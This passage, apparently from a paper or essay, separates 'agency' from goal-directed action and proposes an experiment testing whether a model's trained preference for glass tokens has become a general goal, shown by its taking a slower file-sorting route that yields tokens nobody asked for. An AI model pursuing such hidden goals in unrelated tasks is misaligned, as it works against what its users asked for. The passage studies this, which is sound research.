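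*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses "agency" for behaviour that depends on a lasting internal state and on objectives that the surroundings don't fully supply. It counts bacteria and the Venus flytrap as examples. Agency in this sense and goal-directed action can therefore each occur without the other. A bacterium has its own biological objectives but fails the two criteria for goal-directed action. The console model might meet both criteria even though the experimenter supplied its tokens, its points and its reasons for preferring glass.

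To test whether that preference had become a more general goal, the experimenter could give the model an unrelated job, such as sorting files, without mentioning tokens. One way of doing the job would be slower but would also produce glass tokens. The experimenter would give the same job to duplicates of the model for which glass, not copper, had lost its value. If the model took the slower route and those duplicates didn't, it would be pursuing glass in a task where nobody had asked it to.
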